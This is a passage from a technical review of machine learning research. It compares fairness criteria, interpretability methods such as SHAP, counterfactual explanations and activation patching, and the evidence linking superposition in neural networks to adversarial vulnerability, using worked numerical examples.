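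A fairness criterion is part of what a model is meant to achieve. According to Creager and colleagues, the properties of the test distribution guide learning in domain generalisation, whereas a context-dependent notion of fairness guides it in fair machine learning. More data can show how far a model departs from demographic parity or equalised odds, and what enforcing either would sacrifice. But data can't settle whether it matters more that unqualified applicants from every group have the same chance of acceptance or that an employer can trust acceptances from every group equally.

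Test data are also a less reliable standard in fairness problems because the recorded outcome may itself be unfair. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that a widely used health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. A model could satisfy equalised odds perfectly with respect to cost and still deny them care. Zhao and Gordon's minimum also counts every disagreement with the recorded outcome as an error. When a hospital wants to detect pneumonia, those errors are missed cases and false alarms, but someone who thinks that past discrimination produced the difference in base rates may see some of them as corrections.

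## Do interpretability methods fit the same equations?

Liu and colleagues fit interpretability into their scheme by adapting worst-case augmentation, a training method, to models that are already trained. The fit is exact for one kind of explanation, the counterfactual, but most other kinds fit better into frameworks that interpretability researchers built.

### The survey's formula

The formula describes a search for an altered input x* near the original x:

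$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x':\,\mathrm{dist}(x',x)\le\varepsilon}\ e\big(f(x';\theta)\big)$$

The function e measures something about the model's output, such as how far the prediction has moved or the score for one class. In activation maximisation, e is the score for a class. The search might start from a photograph of a tortoise and look for the nearby image with the highest turtle score, and the changes to the picture are the explanation.

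Liu and colleagues concede that this formula gives less guidance than their others. The limit on distance fits most adversarial defences with hardly any extra work, but each explanation method needs its own derivation. The outputs also differ, since the formula returns an altered input and feature attribution returns a score for each feature.

For a linear model this hardly matters. The earlier score 3a − 2b equals 1 at a = 1 and b = 1. If e is the score and each input can move by up to 0.1, the best change raises a and lowers b, which gives 1.5. The attack on the same model did the reverse and reached 0.5. Both directions come from the weights 3 and −2, and so do the attributions. Setting a to zero would lower the score by 3, and setting b to zero would raise it by 2, so a contributes 3 and b contributes −2. These contributions equal the weights only because both inputs equal 1. At a = 2,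 the weight of a is still 3 but its contribution is 6.

In a nonlinear model, inputs can get large attributions even when a small attack on them barely changes the score. Suppose that a measures how clearly a shell is visible, b measures how blue the background is, and the turtle score is a + b − ab. Either cue alone is enough for a score of 1. When both equal 1, the gradient is zero, so an attacker can't use it to choose a direction, and lowering both inputs by 0.1 only reduces the score to 0.99. Yet the two cues together account for the whole score, and an attribution method that divides it evenly gives each of them a half.

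### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to an input that would have changed the decision. For a rejected loan applicant, it might be a higher salary. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the search for one as

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{dist}(x,x')+\lambda\,\mathrm{dist}'\big(f(x'),y_{\text{desired}}\big)$$

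An attacker can solve the same problem to find an adversarial example. The survey's formula fixes the distance and maximises the effect, while this one minimises the distance needed for a given effect. In the linear model, the attacker needs ε = 0.2 to bring the score down to 0, where the decision changes. That point, a = 0.8 and b = 1.2, is also the nearest counterfactual if distance is measured as the largest change to any one input.

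Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared particular algorithms from the two fields, using locally linear models. An attack called DeepFool moves straight towards the decision boundary. In the example it subtracts 3/13 from a and adds 2/13 to b, which brings the score to exactly 0. A standard counterfactual method minimises the squared gap to a target score plus λ times the squared distance. With a target of 0 it moves in the same direction, but at λ = 1 it stops at a score of 0.07. The two points coincide as λ approaches zero. (The paper gives a positive λ at which they should coincide, but its own formula for the counterfactual falls short of the boundary there.)

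Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared a counterfactual method and an attack that both use a generative model to keep the altered input realistic. The two objectives are identical if the methods use the same generative model and can change every feature. In experiments on data from areas such as lending and criminal justice, they produced more similar results than the other pairs of methods.

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ in what people want from the altered input. Freiesleben describes a bank whose model would have accepted an applicant if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer, which is a counterfactual she can act on. The model would also have accepted her if she had claimed two more pets than she owns. This is an adversarial example, and the bank is unlikely to check the claim. Freiesleben concludes that an adversarial example has to make the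 model wrong, whereas a counterfactual only has to change its answer. A counterfactual also has to be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough to work.

*Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that the choice of distance matters too. Liu and colleagues observe that attacks on images usually use fine patterns that people can't see, while explanations tend to use changes that people find meaningful. For a model that classifies handwritten digits, a useful counterfactual might alter the lower-left stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5, while an attack might scatter dots around a 0 until the model classifies it as a 5. Both fit the same equation, but only people can judge whether a constraint produces meaningful changes.

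### Removing features

SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, removes features rather than searching for a single altered input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) groups 26 existing methods, including SHAP, into one family. Three choices define each method: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise each feature's influence.

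| Method | Replacement for a removed feature | Behaviour measured | Summary of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero | One prediction | Effect of removing the feature alone |
| LIME, for images | A default value | One prediction | Weights of a fitted additive model |
| SHAP | Other values from the data, averaged | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Other values from the data, averaged | Loss on a whole dataset | Effect of removing the feature alone |

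The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. For feature j out of d features, it is

$$\Phi_j=\sum_{J\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(J\cup\{j\})-v(J)\big]$$

Here v(J) is the average output when the features in the set J keep their values and the others are removed. The bracket is what feature j adds to that set, and the fraction makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could be added. In the turtle model, with zero as the replacement, whichever cue is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. Occlusion gives both cues zero, because removing either one leaves the other in place and the output unchanged.

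Integrated gradients also gives each cue ½, but calculates it differently. For each feature, it averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for the shell falls steadily from 1 to 0, so its average is ½.

Liu and colleagues cite the removal framework but prefer the term "perturbation", because a perturbation can take any value, while removal usually fixes the replacement in advance. This lets them include activation maximisation. However, their formula takes a maximum where SHAP takes an average, and it does not specify how to turn altered inputs into scores. The removal framework specifies both steps. Covert and colleagues also used it to create and compare more than 60 new methods by combining its three choices in new ways.

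The choice of replacement values can decide whether an explanation exposes a spurious feature. Suppose that shells and blue water always appear together, in half of all pictures, and that a model looks only at the water. It gives a turtle picture a score of 1, compared with an average of 0.5, and SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the features. One version of SHAP draws replacement values from all the pictures. It gives the water 0.5 and the shell nothing, which matches how the model works, but it has to evaluate combinations that never occur, such as a shell without water. Another version draws replacements only from pictures that match the features it keeps. Because a shell now implies water, each gets 0.25, and a developer might conclude that the model had partly learned to recognise shells. Covert and colleagues argue that only this second method is consistent with the standard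 axioms of probability, but here it hides the fact that the model relies only on the water.

Correlated features also cause problems for rankings. Retraining might produce an equally accurate model that relies on the shell instead. A ranking that stays the same would then be false for one of the two models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

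Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from problems of this kind that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Their taxonomy has five choices: the meaning of a feature's absence, the reference input, the path from that reference, the perturbations that count as local, and the quantity that a method passes backwards through the network. Some methods that look different agree. DeepLIFT, for example, approaches integrated gradients when the steps are small. But disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

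### Fitting a simpler model

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put eight attribution methods into a single formula. Each method approximates the model f near an input x₀ with a simple model g, usually a linear one, whose weights are the explanation:

$$g^{*}=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\ \ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

The noise ξ alters the input, its distribution 𝒵 defines the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures how far g differs from f there. With Gaussian noise and a loss that compares gradients, the formula gives SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. As the noise shrinks, SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient. Random masks and a squared-error loss give LIME, occlusion or SHAP, depending on which masks are more likely. Four of the eight methods use gradients and four alter inputs. Liu and colleagues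 said they had not seen anyone explicitly connect these two groups in print. Six other popular methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, do not fit the formula.

This formula is closer to ERM than the survey's is. The altered inputs are the training examples, the outputs of f are the labels, and g is the model being trained. The rule that weights some masks more than others corresponds to the factor α in sample reweighting. So interpretability does contain a form of reweighted ERM, but it trains the explanation g and leaves f unchanged.

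Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem, under which an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in another, unless f is itself as simple as the explanation. For example, the best linear approximation to x² near x = 1 is 2x − 1. At x = 0.9 it is off by only 0.01, but at x = −1 it gives −3 instead of 1. Every straight line is off by at least ½ somewhere between −1 and 1. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of the best possible worst-case error, but it does mean that an explanation can only be the best for a specified neighbourhood.

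### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive attribution can be a very unreliable sign that raising the feature would raise the score, although people often read it that way. The result applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a reference distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

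Suppose a model has one feature, x, and the score 0.75x² − x, and the reference is x = 0. At x = 1 the score is −0.25, so a complete method has to give the feature an attribution of −0.25. But the slope at that point is +0.5, so raising x slightly raises the score. The attribution also depends on the model's score far from the input. If someone changed the model so that its score at 0 was −1 but left it the same near 1, the attribution at 1 would become +0.75.

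The proof uses this freedom. A user wants to tell apart two ways the model might behave near x, such as rising and falling. For any such pair, there are two models that behave in these ways near x but differ elsewhere so that their attributions are equal. Any test that looks only at the attribution must treat them alike, and therefore

$$\text{specificity}\ \le\ 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the test's lowest probability of being right about any model of the first kind, and sensitivity is its lowest probability for the second kind. If a test is right at least 80% of the time about every falling model, it is right at most 20% of the time about some rising model. A user who ignored the model and answered "falling" 80% of the time would do equally well.

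The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, a condition neural networks meet, and a reference distribution that extends beyond the neighbourhood in question. It does not apply to linear models, where most attribution methods succeed, or to plain gradients, which are not complete. For small enough changes, a gradient-based test can perfectly distinguish a model that responds clearly to a feature from one that barely responds.

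A worst-case theorem might not describe trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some. They trained 10 networks on each of eight datasets, then used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. They recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature many times and checking the model's output each time.

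*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) shows that gradients can be uninformative, meaning that they rule out no pattern of predictions on other inputs. For a linear model, the gradient and one prediction determine every other prediction. But adding 0.001 × sin(10,000a) to the score 3a − 2b changes the score by at most 0.001 and the slope by up to 10. If the model may contain terms like this, the gradient at one point rules out nothing about predictions elsewhere. Limiting the size of the gradient does not help, but limiting how fast it can change does. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but becomes informative when depth is limited. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not remove the problem. The paper covers tabular data and leaves text and images for later work.

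Theorems about counterfactuals use the same mathematics as robustness and fairness. A counterfactual is a single point with a different label, and if the model can be arbitrarily complex, we can't infer anything about neighbouring points from it. But if the score can change by at most 5 per unit of distance and is −0.5 at the counterfactual, every input less than 0.1 away must also have a negative score. Individual fairness imposes the same kind of limit on how fast the score can change. A counterfactual is also informative if it is provably the nearest one. A guarantee that an input's nearest counterfactual lies at distance r is also a guarantee that no smaller attack on that input can succeed. Practical search methods usually don't provide this guarantee, because failing to find a closer point does not prove that there isn't one.

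### Inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability lies outside the survey, but its experiments on a network's internal parts resemble feature removal. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Zhang, Han and colleagues argue that researchers use the same techniques to explain an output by input features, training examples or internal components. Researchers can remove a pixel, remove a training example and retrain, or switch off a neuron, and then measure the effect. Shapley values exist for all three. The comparison also suggests new methods, since researchers use second-order gradients for features and training data but had not yet tried them on components. The three kinds of explanation share techniques but have not been shown to share a formula, because Zhang and colleagues only conjecture that Han's function approximation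 extends to training data and components. They also concede that some methods do not fit their categories.

The basic experiment on components is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some of a network's activations, the numbers its parts compute, with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs of a language model. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one position in the text with the saved one. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer.

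Researchers often measure the movement as a difference between the scores of the two answers. Suppose that "Paris" leads by 4 in the first run, trails by 4 in the second and leads by 2 in the third. The patch has then closed 6 of the 8 points between the two runs. If F is this difference, x the Colosseum prompt and x′ the Eiffel Tower prompt, the effect of patching component k is

$$F\big(x;\ h_k\leftarrow h_k(x')\big)-F(x)$$

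where h_k is the component's activation and the arrow means "replace with". Replacing h_k with an input feature gives the formula for occlusion, with the sign reversed if a positive number is to mean that the original feature helped. Patching every component separately is slow, so a method called attribution patching multiplies each change in activation by a gradient. This is the calculation that gave 3 and −2 in the linear model, applied to internal parts.

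Like occlusion, patching one place at a time can also miss activations that affect the output only together. An unchanged output therefore does not prove that the relevant information is elsewhere in the network, as *PatchLens* concludes. Suppose that the output is the product of two activations, which are both 1 in the first run and both 0 in the second. Patching either one alone leaves the product at 0, but patching both raises it to 1. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) estimates that, in an idealised class of cubic functions with simple linear connections, patching one place at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions when there are two places and 71.4% when there are five.

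Causal abstraction uses patching to test a complete hypothesis about what a network computes. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), including the survey's co-author Maheep Chaudhary, treat the network as a structural causal model whose variables are its activations. The researcher then proposes a simpler causal model that a person can follow. For a network that adds three numbers, the simpler model might first compute S, the sum of the first two, and then add the third.

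Next, the researcher matches S to some part of the network, such as a group of neurons. This part may also be a direction across many neurons, since networks can store several features in overlapping directions. The test, called an interchange intervention, uses two inputs. Suppose the first is 1, 2 and 3, for which both models should return 6, and the second is 4, 5 and 7, for which S is 9. The researcher runs the simple model on the first input but sets S to 9, so it returns 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on the first input, but replaces the activations matched to S with those from its run on the second input. If the network also returns 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. A rival hypothesis, that the network first adds the last two numbers, predicts 1 + 12 = 13 when the researcher copies the activations matched to that sum.

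If the two models agree under every such intervention, the simple model is an exact abstraction of the network with respect to those interventions. Usually they agree under only some of them, and the share of agreements is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues express activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and many other mechanistic methods in this framework, and also connect it to LIME and integrated gradients. The framework therefore covers more of interpretability than the survey's formula does, including the part that the survey excludes. Like the training schemes, it leaves something to the researcher, who has to supply the simple model and the way its variables match the network.

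### Measuring a model and training one

One objection to grouping interpretability with the other methods is that explanations measure a fixed model, whereas the three training schemes define an objective for a new one. Neither the survey's formula nor the formula for patching contains a minimum over θ. Improving an explanation makes it more accurate without changing the model.

Interpretability methods and the training schemes both change an input or an internal part of a network and compare outputs. Two of the three schemes also measure a network whose parameters are temporarily fixed. Worst-case augmentation does this with its attack, and domain-adversarial training does it with its second model. When λ = 0, the main network ignores the second model, which becomes what interpretability researchers call a probe. Interpretability methods therefore correspond to the inner steps of these two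 schemes but have no counterpart to the outer steps, which change the model.

Even the inner steps match only partly. An attacker needs just one damaging change and so looks for a maximum, while SHAP averages over many changes because it must divide credit among all the features. An attack also has a clear test of success, because anyone can run the model and see whether the answer is wrong, whereas an attribution of −0.25 can be correct as a share of the difference from a reference and still be wrong as advice about whether to raise the feature. Both fields change one thing and watch the result, but experiments in every science do the same, so this is weak evidence of a mathematical core specific to these two fields.

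Developers can add an explanation to a training objective, but it may then stop being a good measure of what the network relies on. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model with an extra term that shifted its attention maps, which made the explanation method give misleading results. In adversarial training, including the attack in the training loop helps because each successful attack gives the network another example to learn from. If a developer instead rewards a network for explanations that point to the shell, the network may learn to produce those explanations while still relying on the water.

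## Do adversarial weakness and hard-to-interpret representations have one cause?

Adversarial training is designed to make a network more robust, but it often makes the network easier to interpret too. Adversarial weakness and hard-to-interpret representations may therefore share a cause. One candidate is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons.

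### The older evidence from gradients

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel of an image affected a network's loss. The plots look like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they highlight parts of the image that matter to people. In 2019, Logan Engstrom and colleagues reported a similar benefit for the features that robust networks learn, and Christian Etmann and colleagues connected robustness to clearer saliency maps, which show the pixels that influenced a prediction.

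Tsipras and colleagues explained the difference with a simple model of data in which the label is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 times the label, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. The average of the weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on it more than on the strong feature. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is 1, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature. In this model, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training therefore makes a network stop using weak, "non-robust" features, and the ones it keeps are more like those that people use.

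The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about human alignment rest mostly on visualisations. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) stated the observation mathematically. They divided an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which does not. A model is "off-manifold robust" if noise in the distractor accounts for little of its total sensitivity to noise. They proved that, for small noise, this is equivalent to the model's gradient lying almost entirely within the signal.

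For example, suppose a model's score is 3a + b, where a is signal and b is distractor. With equal random noise in both inputs, the squared change in the score is proportional to 3² + 1² = 10, and b accounts for 1 of the 10. The gradient is (3, 1), so b also accounts for a tenth of its squared length. Srinivas and colleagues found that several kinds of robust training produce off-manifold robustness. The connection also works in reverse. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers to have meaningful gradients, and the classifiers became more robust.

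This theorem makes the connection less surprising. Sensitivity to irrelevant pixels makes a gradient look noisy and also gives an attacker something to exploit, so the two measurements overlap. But the theorem doesn't address spurious features. If blue water predicts "turtle" in the data, the water is part of the signal, and a robust network could have a clean gradient that highlights it. Clear gradients also don't show that a network's internal parts are easy to understand, which is the problem superposition concerns.

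### Three features in two dimensions

In this research, a feature is any property that a network represents, such as a blue background, and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles. It can still hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=\Big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big),\qquad v_3=\Big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

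Later layers can read a feature by measuring how far the activations extend in its direction. If feature i has strength aᵢ, the reading of feature j is

$$r_j=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Here every product vᵢ·vⱼ is −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative readings with zero, as many networks do, recovers the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features look half as strong as they are. The arrangement works well only if features are sparse, meaning few occur at once.

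The overlap makes the network harder to interpret because the first neuron responds to all three features. It also lets an attacker change the reading of one feature by changing the others. Raising one feature by δ lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5δ, so raising features 1 and 2 by δ each lowers the reading of feature 3 by δ, although feature 3 has not changed.

Small overlaps can add up in the same way in a larger layer. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and that the network filters out readings below 0.3. One feature with strength 1 adds only 0.1 to the target's reading. But raising all 100 features by 0.05 adds 0.5, so the network responds as if the target were present. Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who introduced these toy models in 2022, constructed such attacks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues,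 2026) reports that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

However, neither failure requires superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but changing one feature doesn't change the reading of the other. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish superposition from neurons that respond to several things. Small changes can also add up without any overlap, as in a linear score with 1,000 inputs. *Trust but Verify* (2019) derives adversarial weakness from compression alone. When a network reduces a large input to a few numbers, a small change to the input can move those numbers into another class's region.

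In a real network, researchers don't know the features in advance and usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations h from a large dictionary of directions dᵢ, using only a few at a time:

$$\min\ \Big\|h-\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|,\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh+b)$$

Each zᵢ is the estimated strength of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The penalty λ keeps most strengths at zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

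### Changing superposition, then robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied superposition by changing how sparse the features were, and attacked each network by altering its inputs by up to 10% of the average input's size. Networks that represented more features per dimension were more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features lay in opposite pairs. For attacks built like those of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation was about 0.99.

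They then trained networks adversarially at the same levels of sparsity. These networks were more robust and represented fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

The first experiment increases superposition by making the features sparser, which also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change in the data should make the networks trained on sparser features look more robust, so it can't explain why they were less robust. The second experiment keeps the data fixed and shows that adversarial training reduces superposition. It does not show that this reduction protects the network, and robust networks often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict.

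Gorton and Lewis compared existing versions of a real image classifier, ResNet18, that had been trained on ImageNet against attacks of four strengths, including zero. At the same sparsity, autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for the cause. But activations that vary mainly along a few directions are also easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap. In the network's last stage, strongly attacked images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, which fits the theory but could also happen if attacks just produce unusual activations. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could test whether robustness affects superposition but not the reverse.

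### Predicting the attack

If interference causes adversarial examples, the arrangement of features should predict which attacks succeed. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper they first released in October 2025 under another title, tested this on small networks that add up evidence for several classes and choose the class with the most. The networks first compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. To make a network choose class t instead of class s, the best attack changes each input i in proportion to

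$$v_i\cdot(w_t-w_s)$$

where vᵢ is the direction that represents the input, and w_t and w_s are the directions from which the network reads the two classes.

Suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and class 3 lies between them at (0.71, 0.71). In an attack from class 1 to class 2, the changes to the three classes' inputs are in the proportions −1, 1 and 0. If class 3 instead has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the proportions are −1, 1 and −1.41. The attacker now changes the evidence for class 3 most, which would look arbitrary to a person because class 3 is neither the source nor the target.

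Attacks found by a standard search closely matched the predicted direction. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. The theory also predicts when an attack on one network will fool another. In tests, 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the data left the arrangement of features largely to chance, compared with 98% when correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement.

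The prediction formula holds for any linear network, so a good match is not by itself evidence that superposition is responsible. A control experiment provides stronger evidence. When networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with 8 classes in two dimensions but 87.2% with 10 classes in five dimensions, so the number of classes doesn't explain the difference. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial weakness, but not that it is necessary.

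Their results for image classifiers are weaker evidence of cause. They placed a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers and compared the overlap between class directions with the effect of each attack on classes other than the source and target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. So the overlap does shape the attacks. But it made little difference to how often they succeeded:

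| Dimensions for ten classes | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on blurred or otherwise corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that adversarial weakness is not just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on corrupted images rises with clean accuracy but accuracy under attack does not. The figures are also evidence against overlap in the final layer as the main cause. Between the narrowest and widest versions of the network, average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12, yet the share of initially correct images that survived the attack also fell, from about 20% to 15%. Superposition in earlier layers may be responsible, but these measurements cover only the final layer.

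### Robust networks with more features

If superposition causes adversarial weakness, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

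$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

F is 4 when four features are equally active, and about 2.6 when one has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. In 100 toy networks, where the true arrangement is visible in the weights, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values.

Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of several sizes against attacks of increasing strength. The effective number of features grew up to twofold on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. The change also depended on network size. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features and late layers gained up to four times as many. The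 late gains disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width. Bereska and colleagues distinguish an "abundance" regime, in which a network has spare capacity and adds features for defence, from a "scarcity" regime, in which it has to drop some.

These results show that more robustness doesn't always mean fewer features. Interference could still be a cause, because F depends on how active the features are and not on the angles between them. Three equally active features give F = 3 whether they are 120 degrees apart or within 10 degrees of each other. A network could therefore gain features and still become more robust if the new arrangement reduced interference. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks with similar amounts of superposition differed in robustness, which suggests that the arrangement matters.

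The two regimes might also explain why the ResNet results disagree. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes must share the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18's final representation, whereas CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. ImageNet would be a case of what Bereska and colleagues call scarcity, where they also expect fewer features. But reconstruction error and F measure different things, so a proper comparison would need both measures on the same networks. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to adversarial weakness, but that it is still unknown how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks.

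### Evidence from 2026

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training drops non-robust features and that superposition falls because fewer features are left. He gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. At all four sparsity levels he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, the ordinary network dropped none.

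The design makes this outcome likely. The weak features never exceed 0.2, while the attack can move an input by about 1, so an attacker can overwhelm any weak feature. Elimadi also chose levels of sparsity at which robust networks drop more features than ordinary ones. But if his account is right, the common cause is the use of non-robust features, and lower superposition is a side effect of dropping them. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues blamed non-robust features for adversarial examples in 2019. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang suggested a similar shared cause in their 2023 survey of trustworthy machine learning, which is that models do not learn the desired features.

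A second paper, Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), tests whether a robust language model is easier to decompose. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on the same text with and without adversarial attacks. Both versions remained over 99% accurate at choosing which of two names completes a sentence. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust version, and 26% fewer features were active during the task. The variation in the robust version's activations was also concentrated in fewer directions. Elimadi treats this concentration as separate confirmation that the representations are simpler, but it is also the alternative explanation for the lower reconstruction error in ResNet18.

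He then measured how many of the model's 32,491 internal connections were needed to reproduce its preference for the right name, with the remaining connections carrying values from a prompt with the names swapped. The robust model needed more connections for a rough reproduction and far fewer for a nearly complete one:

| Share of the preference reproduced | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
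| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models he trained and with a second collection of text. This is better evidence that robustness can simplify a network's computation than clear gradients are, because it comes from intervening on internal parts while accuracy on the task stays nearly constant. But it covers only one small model and one task. On a second task, comparing years, the robust model performed noticeably worse, so a smaller mechanism there might only reflect a weaker ability.

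Neither paper changes superposition directly in a real network and then measures robustness. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) comes closest by making the features of language models almost orthogonal. This made interventions on single features more reliable, because they affected other features less. The paper leaves open whether it also makes the models harder to attack.

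## Is causality the common core?

Researchers can describe robustness, fairness and explanation in one causal language, by stating how a model's output should respond when someone changes a particular factor. This language helps them choose between training conditions that look alike. But the fields disagree about which features count as spurious, and researchers cannot settle this with a causal graph.

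### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

A structural causal model has a set of variables, an equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes and chance, and a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For example, suppose a photographer takes half of her pictures by the water and half inland. The place determines the background and affects which animal she finds. The animal is a turtle in 95% of the pictures by the water and 5% of those inland, and a tortoise in the rest. The animal and the background together produce the image, and the animal determines the right label. No arrow links the animal and the background, which are correlated only because they share a cause, the place. Statisticians call such a shared cause a confounder.

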